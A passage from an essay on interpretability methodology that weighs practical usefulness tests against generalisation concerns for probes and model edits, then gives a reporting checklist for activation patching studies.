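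In 2025, Neel Nanda, one of Makelov's co-authors, and other colleagues argued for a more practical standard, which Joshi and colleagues describe and then reply to. Under this standard, researchers choose a measurable task on which success would be progress towards their real goal, and judge a method by whether it succeeds. The standard is appealing because it is hard to meet with a plausible explanation alone. A method that catches harmful requests more often than the alternatives is useful, whatever we call its parts. Internal measures, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, have been poor guides to what a model has learned. Practical success can also be impressive, as when concepts extracted from a chess-playing network helped grandmasters improve.

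Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the situations people care about. Probes built on sparse autoencoders have failed when the text changed, and edits to a model's facts have reverted when someone paraphrased the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it has no random comparison and no measure of uncertainty. Pragmatists can answer both points by testing on new kinds of text and using better baselines, but they can't write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of.

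The dispute is easier to settle for a particular claim than in general. A clinic can offer the nutrition course because a trial showed that it works, without knowing why. If the clinic wants to cut everything except the advice on diet, it needs to know that the course works by changing people's diet. Likewise, a company can rely on test results if it uses a probe to flag the kinds of request the probe was tested on. If the company says that the probe will catch new kinds of harmful request because it reads the model's own judgement of harm, good results on the old kinds aren't enough to support that claim.

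### A reporting checklist for patching studies

The checklist below adapts AGReMA's main requirements to networks. It adds comparisons with randomised networks and a search for rival circuits, neither of which epidemiologists can carry out directly on people.

| What to report | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The effect of interest: noising, denoising or both, and the output metric | Readers take one ranking of heads as the only ranking |
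| The assumed path: which component, at which layer and token, and what the patch holds fixed | Researchers mistake a consequence of the model's earlier words for a cause of them |
| The prompts: how the researcher made each pair, everything that differs within it, and which pairs the researcher dropped | Selection changes the population, or an effect of the names passes for an effect of the repetition |
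| The replacement value, and how far patched activations lie from natural ones | Damage from an unfamiliar activation passes for lost information |
| The number of prompt pairs, an interval for each effect, and the number of components tested | The luckiest of 144 heads looks important |
| Every setting tried, and where the claim stops holding | The paper contains only the most favourable setting |
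| Results for random components or a suitably randomised network | The method would have returned an explanation for any network |
| Whether the researcher looked for other circuits, and what they found | "A circuit" becomes "the circuit" |
| The evidence for any concept named in the claim | A head that responds to a final "s" becomes a plural detector |
| The model, task and kinds of text to which the claim applies | A result for GPT-2 small becomes a fact about language models |
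| The prompts and code | Nobody else can check whether a different choice would change the answer |
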